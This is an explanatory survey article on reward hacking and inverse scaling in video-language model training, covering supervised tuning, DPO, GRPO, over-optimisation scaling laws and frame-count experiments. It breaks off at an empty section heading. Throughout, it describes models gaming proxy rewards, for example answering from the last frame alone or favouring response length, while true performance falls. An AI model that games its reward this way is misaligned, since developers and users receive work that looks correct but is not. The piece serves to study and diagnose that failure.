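# Reward hacking and inverse scaling in preference optimisation for video-language models

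## How video-language models are trained and how a reward can be gamed

A video-language model is a language model that takes in a text prompt and video frames encoded as tokens, and produces text. It can answer questions about footage, write captions and locate events in long recordings. The true objective of training is correct text based on what the video shows. No training procedure measures this directly, so each one optimises a substitute, called the proxy reward: closeness to a written caption, a preference between two answers, the score of a learned judge, or a match with an answer key. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while performance on the true objective stays the same or gets worse.

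Reward hacking is older than video models. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Shortcuts are easy to find in video because neighbouring frames show much the same thing, and a model may be able to produce the rewarded answer from a single frame or just the wording of the question. Some researchers also claim that more parameters, data or frames can make video models worse, a pattern called inverse scaling.

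### From a video to tokens

Software first picks T frames from the video, usually at even intervals, and three components then turn them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) writes the chain as

$$Z = \Pi(E(U(F)))$$

where F is the set of frames. The patch embedding U divides them into small patches, taking u consecutive frames at a time. The vision encoder E computes features from the patches, and the projector Π converts those features into the language model's input format. Each group of u frames yields one grid of b tokens, so the language model receives Tb/u visual tokens in all. LLaVA-Video-7B, as *CoPE-VideoLM* (2026) describes it, joins an image encoder called SigLIP to the language model Qwen2-7B.

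*VCap* (2026), which trains a captioning model, allows 200 frames of 256 tokens each, or up to 51,200 tokens per video. According to *CoPE-VideoLM*, most open models with a 32,000-token window take 64 frames regardless of the video's length. That means one frame about every nine seconds for a ten-minute clip, and one about every two minutes for a two-hour film. If an event falls between two sampled frames, it is missing from the input, so no reward can teach the model to use it.

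Settings differ a good deal from model to model. These are the ones that *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for recognising specialised actions, used in its tests:

| Model | Sampling | Maximum frames |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | evenly spaced | 48 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 per second | none stated |
| Molmo2 | 4 per second | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 per second | none stated |
| GPT-5 | 1 per second | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 per second | 256 |

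Some of these caps reflect the testers' computing budget. Two models tested on the same clip may have received quite different sets of frames, which complicates comparing them.

### Supervised tuning

Training usually begins with a pretrained language model and a pretrained vision encoder. After a stage that aligns the two, developers tune the combined model on pairs of a visual input and a reference text. For a video v, a prompt q and a reference text of N tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the loss is

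$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, also called the policy, with parameters θ. At each position the model receives the reference text so far, and training raises the probability of the next reference token. This is a supervised loss and not a reward in the strict sense, because the model generates no text of its own and nobody scores its output. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) treats the loss as a reward, a useful analogy that lets it describe training on captions that a single frame can satisfy as a form of reward hacking, which it calls "temporal hacking".

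Supervised tuning accounts for most of the post-training data in at least some current pipelines. *LoopVL* (2026), a model for still images, used 16.81 billion tokens for supervised tuning and 6 million for reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning can also account for most of the improvement. *RoboJudge* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to grade generated robot videos. Supervised tuning raised its overall correlation score from 0.401 to 0.700, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.719.

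### Preference pairs and reward models

Preference tuning starts from comparisons. For one input x, here a video with a question, developers collect two responses, and a person or an AI judge marks one as better. Call the preferred response $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward r and that only the difference between the two rewards matters:

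$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its probability rises to 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, to 88 per cent.

A reward model $r_\phi$ is often a copy of the supervised model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its training loss as

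$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The loss is averaged over the collected pairs. It falls whenever the reward model raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and the model can use any feature that predicts the annotators' choices to do this. If annotators tended to choose the longer or more confident description, length and confidence increase the reward whether or not the description matches the video.

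Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the supervised model. A reward model is reliable mainly on outputs like those in its training data, and the penalty is meant to keep the policy's outputs close to that data. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

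### DPO

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the best policy for the penalised objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

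The term Z(x) sums over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. It is, however, the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the response $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.

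At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the margin is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), about 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. Each update pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

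DPO is therefore a classification loss on a fixed set of pairs, and its "reward" is computed from the policy's own probabilities. The input x contains the video, but if the text alone is enough to tell the two responses apart, the model can lower the loss without using the video.

### GRPO and verifiable rewards

In the third kind of training the model does write its own answers. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, for mathematics, and developers of video models have taken it up. For each question the policy samples a group of G answers. A rule scores each one, and the algorithm converts the score $r_i$ into an advantage:

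$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, as in the version that Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied to video in *MVP*. With a verifiable reward, $r_i$ can simply be 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, as given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Sun and colleagues also add a format reward for placing the reasoning and the final answer inside the prescribed markers.

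Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each change, and a KL penalty again discourages drift from the reference model. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *FrameGRPO* (2026) also trained with eight answers per prompt, using up to 32 frames and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

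Because of the division, a single right answer among eight gets +2.65, while each right answer in an evenly split group gets only +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions whose answers vary little in correctness. Dropping the division removes the bias, but it also puts less weight on hard questions that the model only occasionally gets right, which may be the ones worth learning from.

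More important for video, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A sentence that correctly describes the fourth frame therefore receives the same advantage as a sentence of filler, provided that both lead to the right option. In some set-ups, such as *VCap*, the vision encoder and projector stay fixed during reinforcement learning, so any gain has to come from how the language model uses the tokens it receives.

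### What counts as reward hacking

Write J(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy π and K(π) for its performance on the true objective. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* defines reward hacking as the existence of a policy $\pi_h$ such that

$$J(\pi_h) > J(\hat\pi) \quad\text{while}\quad K(\pi_h) \ll K(\hat\pi)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that performs the intended task best. The hacking policy beats the intended one on the measure that training uses and falls far short of it on the measure that people care about. How far is "far" the formula leaves open.

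The definition derives from Skalse and colleagues, who call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom causes no such reversal. But if all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Practically every video reward is therefore hackable by this definition, so calling one hackable tells us little until someone measures a loss in true performance.

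*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this standard is too restrictive. It requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, and then sets a threshold for hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that, under this definition, hacking occurs when the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Whether a case counts as hacking can therefore depend on the baseline. If training lifts a video model from 50 to 55 per cent on a trustworthy test, when proper use of the frames would have brought it to 80, the result may count as hacking relative to the intended policy even though it is an improvement on the starting model.

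### A worked example

In the first part of an invented clip, a girl stacks blocks into a tower. In the second, a dog runs in and knocks it down, and the last frame shows the dog among the scattered blocks. The question "What happened to the tower?" has four options: a dog knocked it down, the girl took it apart, a friend carried it away, or it is still standing. The reward is 1 for the first option and 0 otherwise.

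A model that follows the clip from start to finish chooses the first option, but so does a model that attends only to the last frame, because a dog among fallen blocks makes the answer obvious. A model with no access to the video might also choose it, because the word "happened" in a question about a tower suggests an accident. If six of eight sampled answers are right, three from following the action and three from the last frame, all six receive an advantage of +0.58, so GRPO reinforces both strategies equally.

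Suppose the training set contains 100 such questions, of which 90 can be answered from the last frame and 10 need both parts of the clip. A policy that follows the whole video but sometimes loses track gets 88 right. A policy that uses only the last frame gets the 90 right and guesses an average of 2.5 of the other 10, for an expected score of 92.5, so the shortcut has the higher J. On a separate test in which every question needs both parts, the first policy still scores 88 per cent, while the second scores 25 per cent, the level of chance. This meets the definition even though the answer key contains no mistakes. The rule favours the shortcut because most of the training questions can be answered from the last frame. If they had all needed both parts, the same rule would have favoured the policy that follows the video.

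The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a checker limited to the final answer gives the same score to many different ways of reaching it. Verifiable rewards have this weakness even when the verification is perfect.

### Over-optimisation in text models

The invented example compares two finished policies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the gap opens during training, using text models of the GPT-3 series. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy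 and tracked the policy's gold score.

They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

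with coefficients α and β fitted to the data for each method (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, so a smaller β puts the peak further out and higher up. The proxy score, meanwhile, goes on climbing. The authors fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it held, a better check than most fitted curves receive.

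Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, and policies could gain more from them before the gold score began to fall. More comparison data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. Only these two policy sizes were compared. The KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers thought this result might depend on their settings.

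Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall alone, because under the simple noise model they analyse, the true reward would keep growing, though more slowly than the proxy. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops helping. The experiment's main limitation is that its gold standard is itself a reward model, so it measures the gap between two reward models and leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

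DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, on a summarisation task with language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With a loose constraint on that movement, they peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once, while the largest model declined less, especially under IPO.

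Part of their explanation is that, with a finite set of pairs, many different policies can minimise DPO's loss. If one comparison favours response A over B and another favours B over A, any policy that treats A and B equally minimises the loss, even one that gives nearly all its probability to a third response that nobody compared. Within each model size, the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked the pairs had no discernible relation to the win rate, so a developer who watches only the usual training statistics, such as the loss, will not see when the win rate starts to fall.

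*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposed a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Because this gold model is larger, the earlier finding seems less likely to be specific to 2022 models. These results don't establish whether or where the peak occurs for a video model, whose reward can also fail by ignoring half the input.

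### Four kinds of inverse scaling

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) established the term "inverse scaling", which it credits to a 2022 paper by Lin and colleagues. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for text tasks on which larger language models do worse, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. One cause they propose closely resembles the video problem. A task may contain an easier "distractor" task that leads to a different answer. In one winning entry, the questions had an added "not", and models could go wrong by answering the question without it. However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 tasks recovered in sufficiently large models.

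McKenzie and colleagues plotted results mainly against training compute, which rises with both parameters and data. This measure is too coarse for video models, because claims that "scaling hurts" can refer to any of four quantities, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

Inverse scaling in parameters means that a bigger model does worse when data, frames and training steps are held equal. The effect of size also depends on whether the reward model or the policy is bigger. In the text experiments, a bigger reward model helped, a bigger policy over-optimised about as much as a small one, and under DPO small models over-optimised most. Rafailov and colleagues also found that weaker models relied more on response length, a simple feature. If shortcuts in video behave like length in text, small models should be more prone to them, which is the opposite of inverse scaling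 in parameters.

Inverse scaling in training data means that more examples give a worse model. Poorer quality in the added examples and the extra training steps that usually come with more data commonly confound tests for it. Gao and colleagues separated the effects of data and steps for their reward models. Four passes over the same data changed nothing, whereas one pass over four times as much data brought a substantial gain.

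Researchers can increase the number of frames during training, which affects what the model learns, or only at test time, which leaves the weights unchanged. Under a fixed token budget, more frames also mean fewer tokens for each, so accuracy could drop because each frame has less detail rather than because there are more frames. A plateau in performance is different from inverse scaling. When *RoboJudge* raised the sampling rate from 2 to 4 to 8 frames per second, GPT-5.5's correlation scores were 0.620, 0.618 and 0.620, while Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 0.363 to 0.401 and then stopped improving.

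The evidence from text models is strong for only one quantity, the number of optimisation steps. The same model, trained on the same data, first improves and then deteriorates as training continues. Keeping an earlier checkpoint can be enough to fix this, provided that someone measures the true objective often enough to know which one to keep. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the term "inverse scaling" to longer reasoning at the time of answering, which changes neither the weights nor the video.

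## Whether larger models, more data and more frames make video models worse

The claim that video models get worse as developers scale them up rests on few papers. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* calls the pattern the "anti-scaling law", citing *PLLaVA* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) for larger models and *Tarsier* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) for more data. It also uses the term for a drop in performance as videos get longer. Both cited papers describe models that are now two years old. *PLLaVA* found that a larger model performed worse, but a small adjustment removed the deficit. *Tarsier* did not test whether adding more of the same data hurts, and its larger model performed better than its smaller one.

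### Model size

PLLaVA turns LLaVA-NeXT, a family of still-image models, into a video model. It pools features from several frames by averaging neighbouring values, then passes the result to the language model. Xu and colleagues trained versions with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters and scored them on the VideoChatGPT benchmark, in which ChatGPT rates answers on a scale up to 5. The average score rose from 3.12 at 7 billion parameters to 3.27 at 13 billion, then fell to 3.087 at 34 billion, just below the smallest model. The case for inverse scaling in parameters therefore rests on a single drop of 0.18 points.

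The step to 34 billion parameters also changed the underlying language model, because LLaVA-NeXT's 34-billion model builds on one from the Yi family, while the 7- and 13-billion models use Vicuna. The scoring is also rough. Wang and colleagues object that nobody has defined what each point on such a ChatGPT scale means, and that the ratings are not calibrated. The gap of 0.03 between the smallest and largest models is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of model size.

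Xu and colleagues did not blame a shortcut. They noticed that their larger models wrote shorter answers, and put this down to poor video-text training data, which they thought had damaged the language model's ability to write. Their remedy came after training. They had fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a separate change $\Delta W$, so that the final weights are

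$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

Reducing α at test time, which moves the model partway back to the original image model, changed the scores to 3.101, 3.28 and 3.475. The two smaller models' scores hardly changed, while the largest model went from last place to first by a clear margin.

This adjustment changed how far the model was from its starting point, but left the captions, the training loss and the parameter counts the same. The result resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in text models, where true performance fell as the policy moved too far from the initial model. If the same thing happened here, too much tuning on poor captions harmed the 34-billion-parameter model, and its size was at most a reason why the damage showed. The parallel is loose, though, because short answers could lower a ChatGPT rating even if the model was getting just as much information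 from the video.

Independent testing of the same model family suggests the opposite. For *TUNA*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 short clips, averaging 14.5 seconds, and had annotators write down the events in order, including camera movement, scenes, actions and object attributes. GPT-4o splits a model's caption into events, matches them in sequence to the annotators' events, and marks each annotated detail as present, missing or contradicted. Recall is the share of all annotated details that the caption gets right. Precision is the same share with missing details excluded, and the F1 score combines the two. Details that annotators gave a higher weight count for more.

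PLLaVA's F1 score rose from 27.4 with 7 billion parameters to 34.2 with 34 billion. Precision and recall both improved, so the gain did not come simply from writing more. On actions, which usually need more than one frame, F1 rose from 16.5 to 22.3. That is still a poor score, but under an anti-scaling law it would have fallen as the model grew.

Tarsier also comes in 7-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions. Wang and colleagues tested both on several public question-answering benchmarks and on DREAM-1K, their own set of 1,000 clips. Each clip has at least one event that cannot be identified from a single frame.

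| Model and test | 7B | 34B |
|---|---|---|
| PLLaVA, TUNA captions (F1) | 27.4 | 34.2 |
| Tarsier, DREAM-1K descriptions (F1) | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| Tarsier, MVBench (accuracy, %) | 62.6 | 67.6 |
| Tarsier, NExT-QA (accuracy, %) | 71.6 | 79.2 |
| Tarsier, EgoSchema full set (accuracy, %) | 49.9 | 61.7 |

Wang and colleagues attribute Tarsier's gains to the better reasoning of larger language models. But Tarsier, like PLLaVA, starts from LLaVA-NeXT, so the language model family changes along with the size. This makes it hard to tell how much size contributed to Tarsier's gains or PLLaVA's loss. Tarsier's smallest gain is on DREAM-1K, which focuses on events that unfold over time. Size seems to have helped more with multiple-choice questions than with describing what happened, though scores on such different scales can't be compared closely.

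Some small video models beat much larger ones, but these results are weak evidence about scaling. Tarsier2-7B scored 40.1 on DREAM-1K, ahead of Tarsier-34B at 36.3. But Tarsier2-7B also had a newer vision encoder, a newer language model and more than 38 million training examples, and it received 16 frames per clip in the test instead of 8. On TUNA, LLaVA-Video-7B reached an F1 score of 51.0, almost 17 points above PLLaVA-34B. Differences between model families are larger here than the effect of size within a family, so a leaderboard that mixes families can show almost any relation between size and quality.

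### Training data

Wang and colleagues trained Tarsier in two stages. The first used 13.6 million video-text pairs covering captions, action recognition, question answering and other tasks. The second used 500,000 pairs with many detailed, human-written descriptions. They then removed or replaced one part at a time in the 7-billion model:

| Training of Tarsier-7B | DREAM-1K (F1) | MVBench (accuracy, %) |
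|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 34.6 | 62.6 |
| First stage removed | 30.6 | 46.6 |
| First stage replaced with WebVid-10M captions | 31.4 | 48.4 |
| Second stage removed | 25.8 | 60.2 |
| Second stage replaced with 788,000 VideoChat2 pairs | 22.4 | 61.0 |

None of these rows shows the effect of adding more data of the same kind. Removing either stage made the model worse on both tests, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the scale, diversity and quality of data all help. They list a larger pre-training set among their next steps. The paper is therefore poor evidence that more data hurts, though it has been cited for that claim.

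Two things in the Tarsier paper may explain the citation. The first is the last row, where a larger second-stage dataset gave a much worse result than a smaller one. But the two sets also differ in content, and only 7,000 of the 788,000 VideoChat2 pairs are detailed descriptions. The second is how Tarsier's training clips were selected. Wang and colleagues found that a single frame is enough to describe many WebVid videos, so they favoured clips with human or animal movement and used 2.8 million pairs. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* cites Tarsier elsewhere as an example of filtering. But Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect of this filtering by training one model on the filtered clips and another on the full set, with everything else equal.

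The table does contain one comparison in which adding data made a result worse, although Wang and colleagues do not make it. After the first stage alone, the model scored 25.8 on DREAM-1K. Adding the VideoChat2 pairs lowered that score to 22.4, but raised accuracy on MVBench, a multiple-choice test, from 60.2 to 61.0 per cent. The most likely reason is that VideoChat2 taught the model to answer briefly. Short answers leave out events, which lowers recall on DREAM-1K, but they do not reduce accuracy when the task is to pick an option.

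This could count as reward hacking in the broad sense if the model's outputs moved closer to the VideoChat2 texts while its descriptions of new videos got worse. However, the mismatch would be in the form of the answer, and the two scores don't show that the model used fewer frames. Researchers have to rule out answer length before using such a result, or PLLaVA's short answers, as evidence of a visual shortcut.

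*PLLaVA* provides better evidence about the effect of more data than about the effect of model size. Xu and colleagues initially fine-tuned an image model directly on several frames and found that performance levelled off or dropped. In one of their tests, adding 249,000 training samples lowered the score from 2.41 to 1.94, a much bigger fall than the one between their 13- and 34-billion-parameter models. They traced the problem largely to visual features with unusually high values, which dominated the rest. The extra training steps may also have contributed to the drop. To dampen the extreme values, they used pooling, which averages the features over time. This changes how frames reach the language model but does not change the training signal.

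Comparisons across papers are even weaker evidence. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* reports the same MVBench score, 54.6, for VideoLLaMA2, trained on 13.4 million samples, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, trained on 860,000. But VideoLLaMA2 uses an older language model, LLaMA2-7B, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video uses Qwen2-7B, so the equal scores don't isolate the effect of the fifteenfold difference in data. The paper's own experiments vary how much of a text one frame reveals, which tests the effect of the kind of data more directly than either work it cites.

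### Frames

The effect of the number of frames is easier to isolate, because the model can stay the same. In *Stable Curves, Unstable Items*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-NeXT-Video. They froze the weights and asked each model the same questions with different amounts of visual input, starting with the text alone. Decoding was deterministic, so random sampling could not change the answers.

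Their most detailed curve is for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 786 questions about short videos from the Video-MME benchmark. Accuracy was 37.5 per cent from the text alone. It rose to 65.9 per cent with 16 frames, 69.0 with 32, 72.7 with 64 and 76.5 with 128, then fell to 75.8 with 256.

Accuracy levels off between 128 and 256 frames, and the dip at the end is weak evidence of inverse scaling. Only 41 answers changed between the two settings, 23 from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test with frames stored in advance as JPEG images, accuracy was 74.8 per cent at both settings.

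The 41 changes are nevertheless far more than a net loss of 5 answers would suggest. Sun and colleagues write $y_{i,c} = 1$ if the model answers question i correctly with input c, and 0 if it does not. For a smaller input c and a larger one c′, they define the share of n questions that the larger input rescues and the share that it harms:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-y_{i,c})\,y_{i,c'}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_{i,c}\,(1-y_{i,c'})$$

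The change in accuracy is R − H, while the share of questions whose result changed is R + H. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with 16 frames. With 64 frames it corrects 15 of its mistakes but loses 8 of its right answers, so accuracy rises to 67 per cent. An accuracy curve would show the 7-point gain, but not that the model now fails more than one in eight of the questions it got right with 16 frames.

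Over several input sizes, Sun and colleagues use two further measures. Oracle headroom is the gap between the best single setting and an imaginary system that always knows which setting to use for each question:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_c y_{i,c} \;-\; \max_c \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_{i,c}$$

The visual confusion rate is the share of questions that a model gets right with some smaller input and wrong with some larger one. The inputs for the values below are text alone, 16 frames, 32 frames and 64 frames. Each cell gives headroom in percentage points, then the confusion rate in per cent.

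| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME short | 9.8 / 15.9 | 9.5 / 16.3 | 8.8 / 12.5 | 10.6 / 14.1 |
| Video-MME medium | 10.6 / 19.7 | 18.9 / 23.3 | 12.8 / 19.9 | 13.3 / 20.3 |
| Video-MME v2 | 9.6 / 13.0 | 10.6 / 13.2 | 13.6 / 17.5 | 10.7 / 13.8 |
| MLVU | 14.5 / 20.3 | 18.6 / 25.5 | 11.6 / 18.8 | 13.1 / 20.7 |

In every pairing of model and benchmark, at least one question in eight went from right to wrong at some point as the input grew. The confusion rate overstates the harm from extra frames, because a question counts as confused even if the model answers it correctly again later. For example, a model might answer correctly from the text, wrongly with 16 frames, and correctly with 32 and 64.

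Guessing inflates both measures. A model that picked at random among four options, independently at each of the four settings, would score about 25 per cent at every setting, but at least one of its four answers would be right for 68 per cent of questions. That gap would give it 43 points of headroom without using the video. The real models' answers vary far less between settings, but many of their correct answers from text alone must be lucky guesses. Under the simple assumption that Qwen2.5-VL either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, more than half of its correct text-only answers on the short videos would be guesses.

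Sun and colleagues use the term "text overwrite" for cases where a model answers correctly without the video and wrongly with it. On the short videos, models given the largest standard input lost 13.2 to 17.9 per cent of their correct text-only answers. Irrelevant frames may have distracted the model in some of these cases. In others, the model could have replaced a lucky guess with a mistaken reading of the footage, which would hardly be a loss of understanding.

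Sun and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing 64 frames. Evenly spaced and randomly chosen frames gave almost the same accuracy, 73.9 and 74.1 per cent, but 37 of the 786 answers changed. Doubling the number of frames from 128 to 256 changed 41 answers. Much of the change near the top of the curve may therefore come from which frames the model happens to receive rather than how many.

Yet some of the movement is systematic. The same 33 questions confused both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, 2.3 times as many as chance would predict. Counting questions had the highest rate of text overwrite in every model. But of the 190 questions that confused at least one of the two models, 157 confused only one, so a list of questions that more frames make harder for one model would not carry over well to another.

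The choice of frames explains part of the harm. Of 69 questions that the model answered correctly with less input but got wrong with 64 frames, 20 were corrected by choosing a different 64 frames. The other 49 stayed wrong under all three selection methods tried. Sun and colleagues examined 12 cases closely and found events that were too far apart or too hidden to count, a number on screen at one moment that competed with the one the question asked about, and a briefly visible object that the rest of the scene overwhelmed. These cases suggest causes, but 12 are too few to show how common each one is. Duration, brightness and simple measures of motion did not predict which correct answers would become wrong with more frames.

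One experiment held the total number of pixels roughly constant to separate the number of frames from the amount of visual detail. On average, 128 small frames did best, at 75.3 per cent, ahead of 64 medium-sized and 32 large ones. Choosing the best of the three for each question would have given 81.6 per cent, so giving up detail for more frames clearly makes the results worse on some questions.

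Nobody has an oracle that picks the right setting, and building one seems hard. A selector that could use the results from text, 16 frames and 32 frames scored 72.9 per cent, below the 76.5 per cent the model gets by always using 128 frames. A simpler method, which stops early when the model is confident, matched that 76.5 per cent with an average of 87 frames. This saves computation but achieves none of the improvement an oracle would bring.

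Written answers show a similar pattern. On questions and summaries from MLVU, a benchmark of long videos, between 43 and 54 per cent of answers lost more than two points at some larger input, although the largest input usually had the best average. The score counts words shared with a reference answer, so a harmless change of wording also registers as a loss. On AVSD, a dialogue benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL scored 29.2 from the text alone and 30.2 with 64 frames, and Qwen3-VL went from 31.6 to 33.5. Because the video adds only one or two points, AVSD can hardly show whether extra frames help or hurt.

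Sun and colleagues' curves for LLaVA-NeXT-Video stop at 32 frames because the model's context window is 4,000 tokens. They continued to 64 frames or more with the other models.

### Whether a reward was the cause

To show that a reward causes poor scaling, an experimenter would train models at several sizes, or on several amounts of data, under two rewards and keep everything else equal. If results worsened with scale under only one reward, that reward would be the cause. None of the measurements above has this design, though researchers have since tried a version of it with models of 2 to 32 billion parameters.

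*PLLaVA* varied model size while keeping the same supervised loss, then corrected the decline in performance without changing that loss. *TUNA* compares finished models that differ in many ways at once. *Tarsier* comes closest to testing the effect of the proxy reward, because it replaced the training sets and so changed the reference texts, which serve as that reward in supervised tuning. However, the replacement changed the number of examples, the mix of tasks and the length of answers all at once, so the results do not show which change mattered.

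The frame experiments don't vary the reward. Sun and colleagues used frozen models, so any habits the models learned in training were present at every frame count. A model whose accuracy rises with more frames may still be taking shortcuts. If one frame is enough to answer a question, sampling 128 frames instead of 16 makes the input more likely to include that frame. Accuracy would then rise even if the model never connected one moment with the next. To detect this habit, researchers have to control how much can be inferred from a single frame, in both the training texts and the test questions.

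## Temporal hacking: captions that a single frame can satisfy

A caption usually describes far less than its video contains. If a clip shows a man crossing a room and opening a window, but the caption reads "a man in a room", almost any frame is enough to predict the text. In *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (ICLR 2025), Yu, Lin and colleagues argue that training on such texts teaches a video model to ignore most of its frames. They call this temporal hacking and blame it for the anti-scaling law. They also propose a score for how well one frame predicts a text, and a way of generating training texts that take many frames to predict.

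A hypothetical example of temporal hacking uses the film *Zootopia*. In the video summary, Nick, a fox, and Judy, a rabbit, go to an office to ask Flash to check a car's licence plate. A model could learn to produce this summary from the last two frames alone, and relying on so few frames could later lead it to report that Nick is trying to eat Judy.

### Caption prediction as a decision process

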